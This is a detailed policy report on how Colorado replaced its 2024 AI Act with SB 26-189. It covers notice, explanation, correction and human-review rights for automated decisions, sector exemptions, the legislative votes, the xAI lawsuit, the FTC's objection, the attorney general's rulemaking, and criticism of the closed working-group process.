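The 2024 act seemed to allow unlimited appeals, and some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would take up most of their staff's time, according to TSS Colorado. If all 580 of the Denver company's rejected applicants appealed and each review took half an hour, they would take 290 hours, or more than seven weeks of one employee's time. If one in ten appealed, the reviews would take 29 hours. Nobody could say which figure was more realistic, because the act had never been in force. Advocates wanted to keep appeals because automated systems make mistakes about individuals, and often only the individual can spot them.

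The framework kept appeals but limited them. Suppose a nurse in Pueblo applies for a car loan, and the bank turns her down because its software gave her application too low a score. Her file says she has been in her job for four months, but she has been there for four years.

The bank must first give her a clear notice that it uses automated technology in such decisions and tell her how to find out more. A prominent link near the application form would be enough. The 2026 law gives her no right to opt out of the automated technology, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes, and the framework did not include one either. California's rules, which take effect on the same day, require companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, with some exceptions, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

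After refusing the loan, the bank has thirty days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The letter must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the bank reasonably knows them. The bank can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

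Unlike the 2024 act, the framework does not require the letter to give the principal reasons for the refusal. The omission matters little to the nurse, because federal credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the framework lets the bank put everything in one notice. It could matter a lot to a rejected job applicant, who has no general federal right to reasons.

The group left such details to the attorney general, whose office has proposed restoring the requirement to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require those reasons to be specific. A company could not cite only its "internal standards or policies", but it could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a score was one of the main reasons, the company would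 have to disclose it. Businesses have resisted some of these requirements. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that giving people their scores on request could help them reverse-engineer a company's model.

Once the nurse learns that length of employment counted against her, she can ask the bank to correct the four months to four years. She can't demand that it correct the score itself, because the framework excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The framework also doesn't expressly require the bank to rerun the software with the right number. Argento and Gordon listed correction requests among the employer duties that the proposal would remove, but the framework's text keeps them. The two lawyers were right to ask whether job applicants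 could use the right, because the framework tied it to the state's privacy act, which applied only to consumer data. The version of SB 26-189 that the Colorado General Assembly published after Senate amendments on May 6 seems to settle the question in the applicants' favor.

Once the file is corrected, the nurse still needs someone to reconsider the loan decision. The framework lets her request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant evidence without defaulting to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limits and the factors that produced the score.

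But she can have this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the framework does not define the phrase. The bank could read it in several ways:

- **The value of the decision.** An hour of a trained reviewer's time may be reasonable for a $20,000 loan but not for a $300 one.
- **The number of requests.** A lender might review the first fifty requests each month and refuse the rest.
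- **The company's business model.** An online lender with no loan officers could argue that it would be unreasonable to hire any. On this reading, the companies that relied most on automation would owe the fewest reviews.

Other wording weakens the right further. The nurse may "request" a review, but the framework does not require the bank to grant one, and the bank's letter needs to mention review only "if available". Government Technology pointed out at the time that this language did not guarantee a review. The framework also sets no deadline for completing one. The 2024 act limited the right too, but it required human review wherever that was technically feasible. A person can nearly always read a loan file, so the bank could rarely have refused a review because of its cost.

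Legislators and the attorney general have since narrowed the gap. The framework required rules on the explanations by the end of 2026 but made rules on human review optional. The Senate's version of the bill requires the attorney general to write rules on human review too. It says that the bank "shall provide" an opportunity for review on request, though still only as far as commercially reasonable. According to Seyfarth, the August draft lists factors for judging what is commercially reasonable and creates a presumption in favor of review for some adverse outcomes. It also calls for a reviewer who, where feasible, is independent of the original decision-maker and can work without the software's help.

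Crenshaw objected in October that a revised draft was still stricter than the statute, which Crenshaw said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. Crenshaw left out the rest of the definition, including the duty to consider the evidence and not default to the software. Final rules are due before January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The members had reached agreement in March partly by choosing a phrase that each side could interpret its own way. Seven months later, businesses and the state were still arguing over what that phrase should require.

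### Which software the law covers

The framework replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology," or ADMT. ADMT means any technology that processes personal information and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person.

This is broader than the 2024 act's definition in one way. Argento and Gordon point out that the act applied only to systems that draw inferences, while the framework could cover any computation. Suppose the bank scores loans with a formula, written by a programmer twenty years ago, that adds ten points for each year in a job. That formula probably would not have counted as AI under the act, but it would count as ADMT under the framework. This makes sense for applicants, since a crude formula can lead a bank to wrongly refuse a loan as easily as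 a sophisticated model can.

The framework then excludes calculators, databases, spam filters, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It also excludes tools that only summarize, translate or organize information for a person to review. Coltrain and Klamann reported that large language models such as ChatGPT would not be affected, but the framework excludes a chatbot only if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in such decisions. This would probably have reassured Logan Cerkovnik, the Denver founder who had worried about what banks might do with his general-purpose model. If he never sold the model for lending and his terms prohibited that use, he would have a good argument that the law did not apply to him.

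The group also removed legal services from the list of consequential decisions, as Mayer Brown noted, which left seven fields. The definition excludes advertising, routine scheduling and most fraud prevention. The fraud prevention exclusion addresses the Colorado Bankers Association's May 2025 complaint about notices for blocked card payments.

ADMT falls under the law only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Under the 2024 act, an output only had to assist in a decision and be capable of altering the result. Mayer Brown considers the new test a higher bar.

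The two tests often give the same result. If the Denver company interviews only the twenty applicants with the highest scores, its software is covered under both. The results may differ when a person also looks at the file. For example, a loan officer might see the nurse's low score, read her whole application and refuse her. The 2024 act would have applied because the score could have changed the officer's decision. Under the framework, someone has to work out whether the score did affect the decision. If the bank concludes that it did not, the nurse gets no explanation and may never learn that the score's role was in question.

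The framework allowed the attorney general to clarify the test with presumptions and examples. Crenshaw says the October draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the nurse would be worse off without a presumption, because the state would have to prove what the bank's loan officer was thinking, and only the bank has records of how the officer reached the decision.

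### Hospitals, insurers, schools and banks

The members decided against exempting hospitals and insurers completely, though the text they approved comes close. It treats each sector differently:

| Sector | Notice of automated decisions | Explanation after a refusal | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers and landlords | Yes | Yes | If commercially reasonable |
| Banks and other lenders | Yes | Yes, in one notice with the federal one if they wish | If commercially reasonable |
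| Schools and colleges | Yes, through existing student-record notices | Yes, through the same channels | Through existing complaint or appeal procedures |
| Hospitals | A general notice about "advanced technologies" | Only for decisions on financial assistance | Information about it for financial assistance, "where applicable" |
| Insurers under the state's insurance algorithm law | None | None | None |

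These rules cover what each organization does for its customers, patients or students. When a hospital or an insurer uses software to hire its own staff, it has the same duties as the Denver company.

Colorado already had a separate law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside data, algorithms and predictive models. The framework says that an insurer "subject to" that law is deemed compliant in its insurance business. Read literally, an insurer could violate the insurance law and still count as complying with the framework. But the next clause requires insurers that have not met the standard to give notices and explanations, so the drafters may have meant that insurers had to obey the insurance law to qualify. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law as enacted, supports the second reading. It says that exempt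 entities are exempt only to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations. Under either reading, a driver whose insurer refuses her a policy because of a risk score has no right to human review under the framework.

The framework does not apply to hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the 1996 federal medical privacy law, or to their contractors' services for them, except in employment. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon says this expands the 2024 act's exemption to cover most of what health care organizations do with AI. If hospital software ranks patients for a scarce specialist appointment and puts someone near the bottom, the hospital does not have to explain this to the patient. HIPAA does little to help, because it governs who may see a patient's records and does not regulate whether software ranks patients fairly. HIPAA also covers health insurers, so a patient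 whose insurer uses software to deny a claim is in much the same position.

The exception for financial assistance is the main protection that patients kept. A hospital that uses software to decide who qualifies for discounted care must describe the decision and the software's role, list the types of information it relied on, and explain how to correct errors and request a human review. Nobody has said publicly who asked for this exception, but it fits the work of the Community Economic Defense Project and the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, which both had consumer members in the group. The Senate later limited the hospitals' exemption to health care providers operating from a location in Colorado and left them subject to the rules on sharing liability for discrimination.

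School districts remained under the law but could use procedures they already had. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents and adult students the right to inspect school records and request corrections. Under the framework, a school covered by FERPA can give notices through its FERPA procedures and handle requests for reconsideration through its usual complaint or appeal process. Roger Gose, who represented school executives in the group, told The Gazette that districts could follow FERPA "instead of coming up with an extra process". He said most of what districts do would no longer trigger much paperwork. The framework also excludes classroom personalization and routine academic administration, so software that chooses a pupil's next math exercise would not require a notice.

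This works better for current students than for applicants. FERPA gives rights over records only to people who have attended the school, which excludes rejected applicants. When Governor Polis signed the 2026 law, Klamann reported that it would require notice to prospective college students. But a college that relied entirely on its FERPA procedures might have no procedure for an applicant who wanted a human to reconsider the decision. Neither the framework nor the Senate's version of the bill addresses this.

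Banks fared worse than under the 2024 act, which treated them as compliant if they already followed comparable rules. The framework gives them only the combined notice and some protection for confidential information. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* says that the new bill has none of the old act's exemptions for federally regulated entities. That is broadly right for banks but too sweeping, given how hospitals fared. As a result, the nurse in Pueblo can ask her bank for a human review that the 2024 act might not have given her, if the bank finds the review commercially reasonable.

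## Whether the agreement held in the legislature

Robert Rodriguez introduced the working group's text as Senate Bill 26-189 late on May 1, 2026, 45 days after Polis announced the agreement and 12 days before the session had to end. The other main sponsors were Senate President James Coleman, House Majority Leader Monica Duran and Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon. Because leaders of both chambers sponsored it, the bill was unlikely to stall in committee as Rodriguez's August 2025 bill had. It reached the governor in 11 days.

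### The votes

The Colorado General Assembly recorded these votes:

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5–0 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| May 7 | Full Senate | 34–1 |
| May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11–0 |
| May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10–1 |
| May 9 | Full House | 57–6 |
| May 12 | Senate accepts the House's changes and passes the bill again | 34–1 |
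| May 14 | Polis signs | |

The bill won final passage on May 12, after the House amended it and the Senate voted again. The Miami Herald reported that it was headed to Polis by the afternoon of May 9. The official record shows seven votes against passage, one in the Senate and six in the House, while the Herald reported that only eight legislators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. The Herald's count covered every vote on the bill, so the eighth opponent may be the representative who voted no in the House Appropriations Committee, if that person did not also vote no on the floor.

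By either count, the replacement was far more popular than the 2024 act, which 29 legislators had opposed. Its sponsors also included people who had fought each other in August 2025. Among them, the Colorado General Assembly's signed copy lists Mark Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 act; Brianna Titone, who had taken her name off the bill that delayed it; Judy Amabile, who had voted against Rodriguez's August bill in committee; and William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, who had sponsored the rival House bill.

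### How the members defended the text

Members of the working group repeatedly asked legislators not to change the bill. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative told the Senate committee on May 5 that legislators must thoroughly vet any change that departed from the group's work, because it "may disrupt the balance and compromise," Westword reported. He had reason to worry, because if the Chamber of Commerce won back a longer cure period, for example, advocates could ask for a private right of action in return, and the members had never agreed on how to handle such requests. But Fox testified in support of the bill before the committee even though it already had a shorter cure period than the framework.

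Most of the other members who testified also supported the bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the hearing, Anaya Robinson, Marissa Molina and Roger Gose spoke in favor, as did Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, which in March had voted yes only with revisions. Twelve witnesses supported the bill, ten asked for amendments and nobody opposed it. The group's facilitator, Berrick Abramson, was neutral. A year earlier, Rodriguez's bill to amend the 2024 act had no supporters at its hearing.

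Nine of the ten witnesses who wanted amendments came from outside the working group, as far as its membership is known. The tenth, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber, praised the group's work to the committee but testified to amend the bill. Shortly before the hearing, she had told The Gazette that the bill was probably as strong as it could be and that legislators had largely respected the group's consensus. She did not say in those remarks what the Chamber wanted to change. It was most likely the right to cure, since that was where the bill departed most clearly from what the group had approved.

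The hospital association told The Gazette that it supported the bill and was "grateful to have been involved" in the process that shaped it. This makes it more likely that hospitals were represented in the group, though the association could have been involved in other ways.

The main threat to the text came on May 9, when a representative tried to amend the bill beyond the terms of the deal, then dropped the attempt. The House voted 50 to 13 that day on a motion labeled "PERM" in its record, which was probably a request for permission to offer a late amendment. If so, most representatives were willing to consider a change even though the working group's members had asked them not to make any.

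### What legislators changed

The bill picked up six amendments on its way through the two chambers. One of them, from the Senate Appropriations Committee, probably added the money for the attorney general's office. Together with the changes that Rodriguez made before he introduced the bill, they produced these main differences between the framework and the signed act:

| Subject | Framework | Signed act |
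|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a violation | 90 days | 60 days |
| End of the right to cure | None | January 1, 2030 |
| Written statement describing the fix | Required | Not mentioned |
| Human review | A person may request it | A company must provide it on request, if commercially reasonable |
| Rules on human review | Optional | Due by January 1, 2027 |
| Job applicants' right to correct data | Unclear | Explicit |
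| Health care providers' exemption | No limit on location | Only for providers operating from a location in Colorado |

Almost all of these changes favor consumers. The main exception is that the signed act drops the framework's requirement that a company provide a written statement after fixing a violation. The act also omits the framework's language that let the attorney general seek a court order even after a fix.

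The limit on the health care exemption seems to have caused little trouble, since the hospital association said it supported extra safeguards for patients when no Colorado-based provider oversees an AI tool. The limit also doesn't harm the association's members, because they operate in the state.

The right to cure was more contentious. Until 2030, the bill would give a company 60 days after a notice of violation to fix the problem, a month less than under the framework. From 2030, the attorney general could sue without warning. Rodriguez called the framework's version a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said that by 2030 the people building this technology should know whether they were giving a disclosure.

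Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist, told The Gazette that he was comfortable with everything in the bill except this part. He argued that a startup founded two years from now might not know which disclosures applied to it, and should have the same right as any other business. His point about the expiry date is fair, because a company founded in 2031 will be as new to the law as companies are today. But it will also have at least four years of rules, examples and other companies' notices to draw on, and the notice itself is simple. It is harder to judge whether a tool materially influences a decision, and a new company could easily get that wrong.

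The Gazette also mistakenly reported that the working group had left the right to cure out of its draft. The framework contains a detailed right to cure. Burrows may have meant that the group had not included an expiry date for it.

The attorney general's duty to report to legislators also expires on the end date, because it is in the same subsection as the right to cure. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has filed, how many cure periods it has offered and how many companies failed to meet them. Legislators will therefore get only two reports before they have to decide whether to extend the right to cure.

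### Was it "98%" the group's bill?

Before the committee amended the bill, Rodriguez told The Gazette that it was "98%" based on the group's proposal, with some revisions to make it easier to understand. He did not explain the figure, but it is about right by length, since the substantive changes take up roughly half a page of the 24-page act, or 2 percent. A word-for-word comparison would probably give a figure below 98 percent because of the rewording. Westword called the bill virtually identical to the draft "with one exception", the right to cure. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Committee Unanimously Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework* said more cautiously that the bill would enact "many of the recommendations" of the task force.

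Cutting the cure period from ninety days to sixty changed only one word, and the expiry date took one line, but the right to cure was among the terms that members had found hardest to settle. Rodriguez described the expiry date as the only change he requested, which leaves out the thirty-day cut. The deal held on nearly everything, including the terms on liability, the removal of impact assessments and the ban on private lawsuits, but businesses lost part of what they had won on enforcement.

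### Rodriguez gives up impact assessments again

Rodriguez had wanted a bigger change and, according to the Miami Herald, privately tried to put impact assessments back into the bill. He thought this would have been a "nice way to go" and would have given some protection to companies that completed the assessments, as the 2024 act would have.

Rodriguez said the assessments were the big issue for venture capitalists and startups, and that startups would find them harder to complete than larger companies would. He agreed to drop the idea because it risked breaking up the coalition behind the bill. Whether he needed to drop it depends partly on whether the assessments would have been mandatory, which he has not said publicly. Startups could have ignored an optional assessment that gave a company a legal defense, though their customers might still have demanded one. A mandatory assessment would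 have brought back the cost that Burrows and others had spent months negotiating away.

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at a New York University center on business and human rights, told the newspaper that dropping the assessments was the wrong choice because they can prevent bias before it affects anyone. Rodriguez seems to have agreed with her but thought he could not get the votes to keep them, or that keeping them would turn the interest groups against the bill.

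On May 5, he said in the Senate Democrats' press release that the bill struck "an appropriate balance", but he told the committee, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that." He complained that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and blamed the money that technology companies had spent. The remarks to the committee are probably closer to what he thought, since a sponsor rarely criticizes his own bill in a press release. But "no requirements" is an exaggeration, because companies must still provide notices, explanations and corrections.

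When Polis signed the bill, Rodriguez told CBS News that the 2024 act had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time. Bacon told the House on May 9 that almost anyone who had worked on the new bill would say it did not go far enough. That may be true of those on the consumer side, but Burrows called the bill "a massive improvement" on the 2024 act and wanted more lenient enforcement.

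### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, while Rodriguez was preparing the bill, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the company argued that the act's rules on discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change what their models produce to suit the state's preferred views. It also relied on the Constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection, and on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time the federal government had gone to court to overturn a state AI law under Trump's December order.

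Phil Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, since legislators might replace the act before it took effect. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, the order protects companies from investigation and penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law while the case continues. The 14 days begin only after that ruling, which could be many months away, although the Gazette described the order as a 14-day stay.

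News and legal accounts also differ on whom the order protects. Bloomberg describes a general pause, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. If the second account is right, the Denver company still had to be ready by June 30 unless legislators acted.

xAI's suit affected the two sides differently. A general pause in enforcement made the June deadline less threatening to businesses, so they had less to lose if the bill failed. Consumer groups could no longer count on the 2024 act as a fallback, because a court might strike it down and the state had agreed not to enforce it in the meantime. This probably made the weaker bill look better to them. But the members had reached their agreement before xAI sued, so the suit could at most have helped hold the deal together. No legislator seems to have said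 publicly that it changed a vote. Rodriguez came closest when he told the committee that the bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI.

Replacing the 2024 act did not necessarily end xAI's lawsuit. According to HR Dive (2026), xAI had to request its injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopted either rules for the act or a new law. That would have made the deadline June 11. But Baker McKenzie writes that the parties agreed to wait until the attorney general issued rules under the act or any successor law, which would put xAI's next step around the beginning of 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing in October, which fits the later date.

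If xAI redirects its case to the new law, its argument will be harder to make, because SB 26-189 does not require developers to prevent discrimination and mostly requires them to give their customers documents. The company could still challenge the law's liability rules, as a federal agency did in July.

### The Federal Trade Commission's objection

On July 1, less than two months after Polis signed the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The agency warned that companies risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

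Much of the proposal was about the act Colorado had just repealed, but Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) quotes the commission as writing that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The commission argued that SB 26-189's liability rules pressure developers to change their models' outputs. It suggested that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, might override the state law.

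The argument is weak when applied to the new law, which relies on discrimination laws Colorado already had. If the résumé vendor feels pressure to stop its software from scoring older applicants lower, most of that pressure comes from the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which also applies to decisions by human recruiters. Correcting a biased score can also make it more accurate. An agency's policy statement cannot strike down a state law, though it can make companies nervous about complying with one.

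The commission took comments until July 31. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined other organizations in asking it to withdraw the proposal (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). It is unclear whether the commission has since adopted a final version. Polis had asked the working group to stay close to national standards, and its members removed most of what the White House had attacked, but the new law still did not win federal approval.

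### Writing the rules

Legislators left many details to Weiser's office, which must settle them by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Unlike the working group, the office must work in public. The act requires it to take written comments, hold at least one hearing and consult consumer advocates, developers and deployers.

The Colorado Attorney General took informal comments until July 13, filed draft rules on August 11 and promised a revised draft by September 23. The revised draft is dated October 6, which left less than three weeks to study it before the public hearing on October 26. Even if the office had adopted final rules the day after the hearing, companies would have had only about two months to prepare.

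Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time at the hearing. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted comments asking for stronger rules.

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the Colorado Chamber, asked that no duty under the rules apply until twelve months after the final version appears. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a promise does not bind anyone later. This matters more than usual in Colorado because Weiser has to leave office the same month the law takes effect. Even if the rules were delayed, the act itself would still require notices, explanations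 and human review from January 1, and only legislators can change that date.

Crenshaw also wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones rather than isolated errors. The consumer side had won exceptions to the right to cure in the working group, and this definition would narrow them. Under it, the Denver company could perhaps fail to send notices several times, correct each failure when warned and still claim sixty days to fix the next one.

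The dispute between business and consumer advocates had therefore resumed by October, but the organizations known to have led it were national and had no known seat in the working group. None of the group's named members seems to have publicly called for reopening the deal since Polis signed the bill. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027, as the date by which companies must comply. It is unclear whether Weiser's office had adopted its final rules by early December.

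## Criticism of the closed process and the replies to it

Few people criticized the working group's private meetings on the record. Much of the published criticism is in reporters' own words, and the outside groups that testified on SB 26-189 objected to the bill's contents, not to how the working group had written it. The complaints concern secrecy, missing groups, legislators' small role and the weakness of the resulting law.

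### Secrecy

Axios wrote in May that critics saw the unusual alliance behind the bill as "a warning sign about legislation crafted behind closed doors," but it did not name or quote any of them. Coltrain and Klamann described the group as small and cloistered by design. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) described months of closed-door negotiations. These are reporters' descriptions, and no named person seems to have made the complaint publicly.

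The complaint about the closed process is still reasonable. Anyone can compare the 2024 act with the framework and see that the framework drops impact assessments and adds a right to cure, but not what the members gave up in exchange for what. Suppose a patient wants to know why a hospital need not explain how its software ranked her for a specialist appointment. The members were still arguing over an exemption for hospitals shortly before they voted, so somebody pressed for one and others partly gave way. The group has published nothing that would tell her who was on each side or what those who gave way got in return. In 2024 she could have read the competing proposals on the legislature's website.

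Defenders reply that the open process had failed. According to The Sum & Substance, Polis was frustrated that the 2024 task force had debated in public and stayed divided, so he called together a second group that worked out its differences "outside the spotlight". Westword reported that Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce told senators the agreement showed what was possible "when you put the right people in the room". Privacy also lets negotiators try out a concession before their own side can object.

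The comparison with 2024 is weaker than it looks because privacy was only one of the differences. The new group was also smaller, had a professional facilitator and no legislators, and had a law to draft. Private bargaining had also failed during the August 2025 special session.

Privacy probably helped the members make concessions, but that was less of a reason to keep the votes and requested revisions private after March 17, when the group had finished bargaining. But the members still had to defend the text at the Capitol, and a list of everything each of them disliked would have shown opponents which provisions to attack.

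### Groups outside the room

At the Senate hearing on May 5, groups with no known seat in the working group asked for changes that often conflicted:

| Group | What it asked for | On the 2024 task force? | Closest known or likely ally in the working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWA Local 7799, a local of the Communications Workers of America | Remove the right to cure | No | Possibly the Colorado Education Association |
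| Colorado AFL-CIO | Remove the right to cure; make up for the loss of risk analyses, impact assessments and annual reports | Yes | ACLU of Colorado |
| Data & Society, a research institute | Yearly audits by developers and deployers, with reported results | No | None known |
| Consumer Reports | Amendments, contents unknown | Yes | ACLU of Colorado |
| Towards Justice, a legal nonprofit | Amendments, contents unknown | No | ACLU of Colorado |
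| TechNet | Shorter explanations to people who get an adverse decision | Yes | Colorado Technology Association |
| American Innovators Network | Remove the end date on the right to cure | No | Adam Burrows |

The Sum & Substance's account of the hearing is the source for most of these requests. The Colorado General Assembly's official record lists Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports and Nina DiSalvo of Towards Justice as wanting amendments, but does not describe the amendments. It does not list the AFL-CIO's Robert Lindgren or TechNet's Andrew Wood, although The Sum & Substance reports what both asked for. They may have sent written testimony, or the record may be incomplete. Several members of the working group are still unidentified, so one of these seven groups could have had a seat that no reporter mentioned.

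None of the seven seems to have complained publicly about being left out. The argument that they should have been included is based on what they asked for.

Jade Kelly, the president of CWA Local 7799, said the right to cure would remove one of workers' and consumers' main protections against discrimination. That overstates the effect, because a company that fixes a missing notice can still lose a discrimination case. But a job applicant who never gets the notice may not find out that software scored her, and is then unlikely to sue. Lindgren said workers would have fewer protections without the reports that the 2024 act required.

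At least one union probably took part in the talks, since The Sum & Substance reports that all the members, "from unions to consumer groups to business associations", signed off on the draft. If it was the Colorado Education Association, a teachers' union whose witness supported the bill, its priorities may have differed from Kelly's. Robert Rodriguez said he had written the bill with consumer protection in mind more than employment concerns. Labor groups could therefore have taken part in the talks and still disliked the result.

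In December 2024 the ACLU of Colorado signed a joint letter with the AFL-CIO, Towards Justice, Consumer Reports and others, posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). The signers called it "essential that stakeholder collaboration continues". When the working group met ten months later, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU had a seat, but this earlier alliance did not make him a delegate for the other signers. Robinson supported the bill on May 5, while three of those organizations wanted changes to the bill. He does not seem to have said publicly whether he consulted them during the talks.

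The gap is clearest in the case of Data & Society, whose policy manager, Serena Oduro, wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems every year. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who testified as an individual, expected many complaints because studies had found widespread discrimination by such systems. He thought the attorney general's office was "not resourced for the massive scale of violations" and asked for a private right of action. Both worried about discrimination that shows up only across many decisions, which the framework's individual rights are poorly suited to catch. The legislature had reserved a seat on the 2024 task force for an expert in measuring bias, but no known member of the working group did that kind of work.

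The technology groups had less reason to feel unrepresented. Wood warned that the explanations could force companies to reveal proprietary information, and wanted them limited to the categories of information behind a decision. The framework already let companies withhold trade secrets, which answers part of his concern. Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network called the right to cure a "critical Band-Aid", particularly for small developers with much larger customers, and asked Rodriguez not to let it expire. Burrows, who was in the group, felt the same way. Rodriguez had added the end date, so on this point Onumah was asking legislators to return to the group's text.

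Supporters of the process answer that the group was unusually broad. At the hearing they stressed the "rare group of stakeholders" behind the bill, according to Reed Smith. Hospitals, educators and advocates for poor and disabled people told senators that the bill was more workable than the 2024 act. It could hardly have satisfied every group, since Kelly wanted to abolish the right to cure and Onumah wanted to make it permanent. But conflicting demands are a poor reason for leaving a group out, because the known members started nearly as far apart on liability and still reached agreement.

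Some outside groups were fairly satisfied in the end. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition that includes the AFL-CIO, welcomed the bill's passage, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Dennis Dougherty, the AFL-CIO's director, had promised before the hearing that the coalition would keep watching the disclosures owed to workers, patients and consumers. The AFL-CIO seems to have wanted a stronger bill but preferred this one to another failure.

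### The legislature's role

The Miami Herald described the legislature as being in "odd, if not unprecedented, territory" because outside interests had negotiated the bill and any change could break their truce. This too is a reporter's description. Legislators complained about the bill's contents, but none seems to have objected publicly to receiving a finished text. Representative Brianna Titone, whom the process had excluded, worried that the bill might change. In March she told The Colorado Sun that the draft was a meaningful step, "but only if the proposed bill can stay on this trajectory".

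The objection is still serious, because voters cannot remove members of a working group as they can legislators. The members answered to the governor who had appointed them and to their own organizations. When they asked legislators to leave the text alone, they were asking elected officials to accept the group's answers to questions such as whether a rejected applicant may sue over a missing notice.

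The public had little time to comment on the bill. Rodriguez introduced it on a Friday evening, and the committee heard it the following Tuesday. A union officer who first saw it on Saturday morning had three days to read it and prepare testimony. The House passed it four days after the hearing.

The hearing was short: the sponsors began at 2:06 p.m., and the committee had voted by about 3:32. The nine outside witnesses who wanted changes shared roughly half an hour. The committee adopted two amendments, but the sponsors had handed out both before the first witness spoke, so the testimony cannot have prompted them. The signed act included none of the main changes that labor groups and researchers wanted. It kept a right to cure until 2030 and added neither yearly audits nor a right to sue.

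One defense of the schedule is that the framework had been public since March 17, seven weeks before the hearing, and the bill followed it closely. But there was no official place to send comments on the framework, and nobody outside the group could be sure which parts would survive. The shorter cure period, for example, appeared only with the bill. The group was partly responsible for the rush because, according to The Sum & Substance, it met for several months longer than planned.

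The Colorado Technology Association had opposed Rodriguez's late rewrite in the spring of 2025 but supported this bill, though the schedule was almost as tight. The schedule evidently bothered the association less this time because it had spent five months helping to write the bill, an opportunity that groups outside the working group did not have.

Legislators could still change the text, and they changed its provisions on the right to cure and human review. In March, Furman had told TSS Colorado that the agreement "doesn't mean there won't be additional changes in the legislative process", although she hoped most of it would survive. Working group members could also point out that when legislators ran the negotiations themselves in 2025, they passed only a delay.

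### A weaker law

Critics of the result spoke on the record. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, the New York University policy adviser who wanted to keep impact assessments, told the Miami Herald that SB 26-189 "is very limited" without them. She had some sympathy for small companies but said the assessments were not a bad idea just because they were burdensome. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the bill repeals significant portions of the 2024 act.

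Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the bill put more of the work on the individual. The 2024 act would have required companies to look for risks before using a system, whereas now a person has to notice a bad decision and contest it. He compared the old rules to walking and the new ones to crawling, but added, "we're still moving forward."

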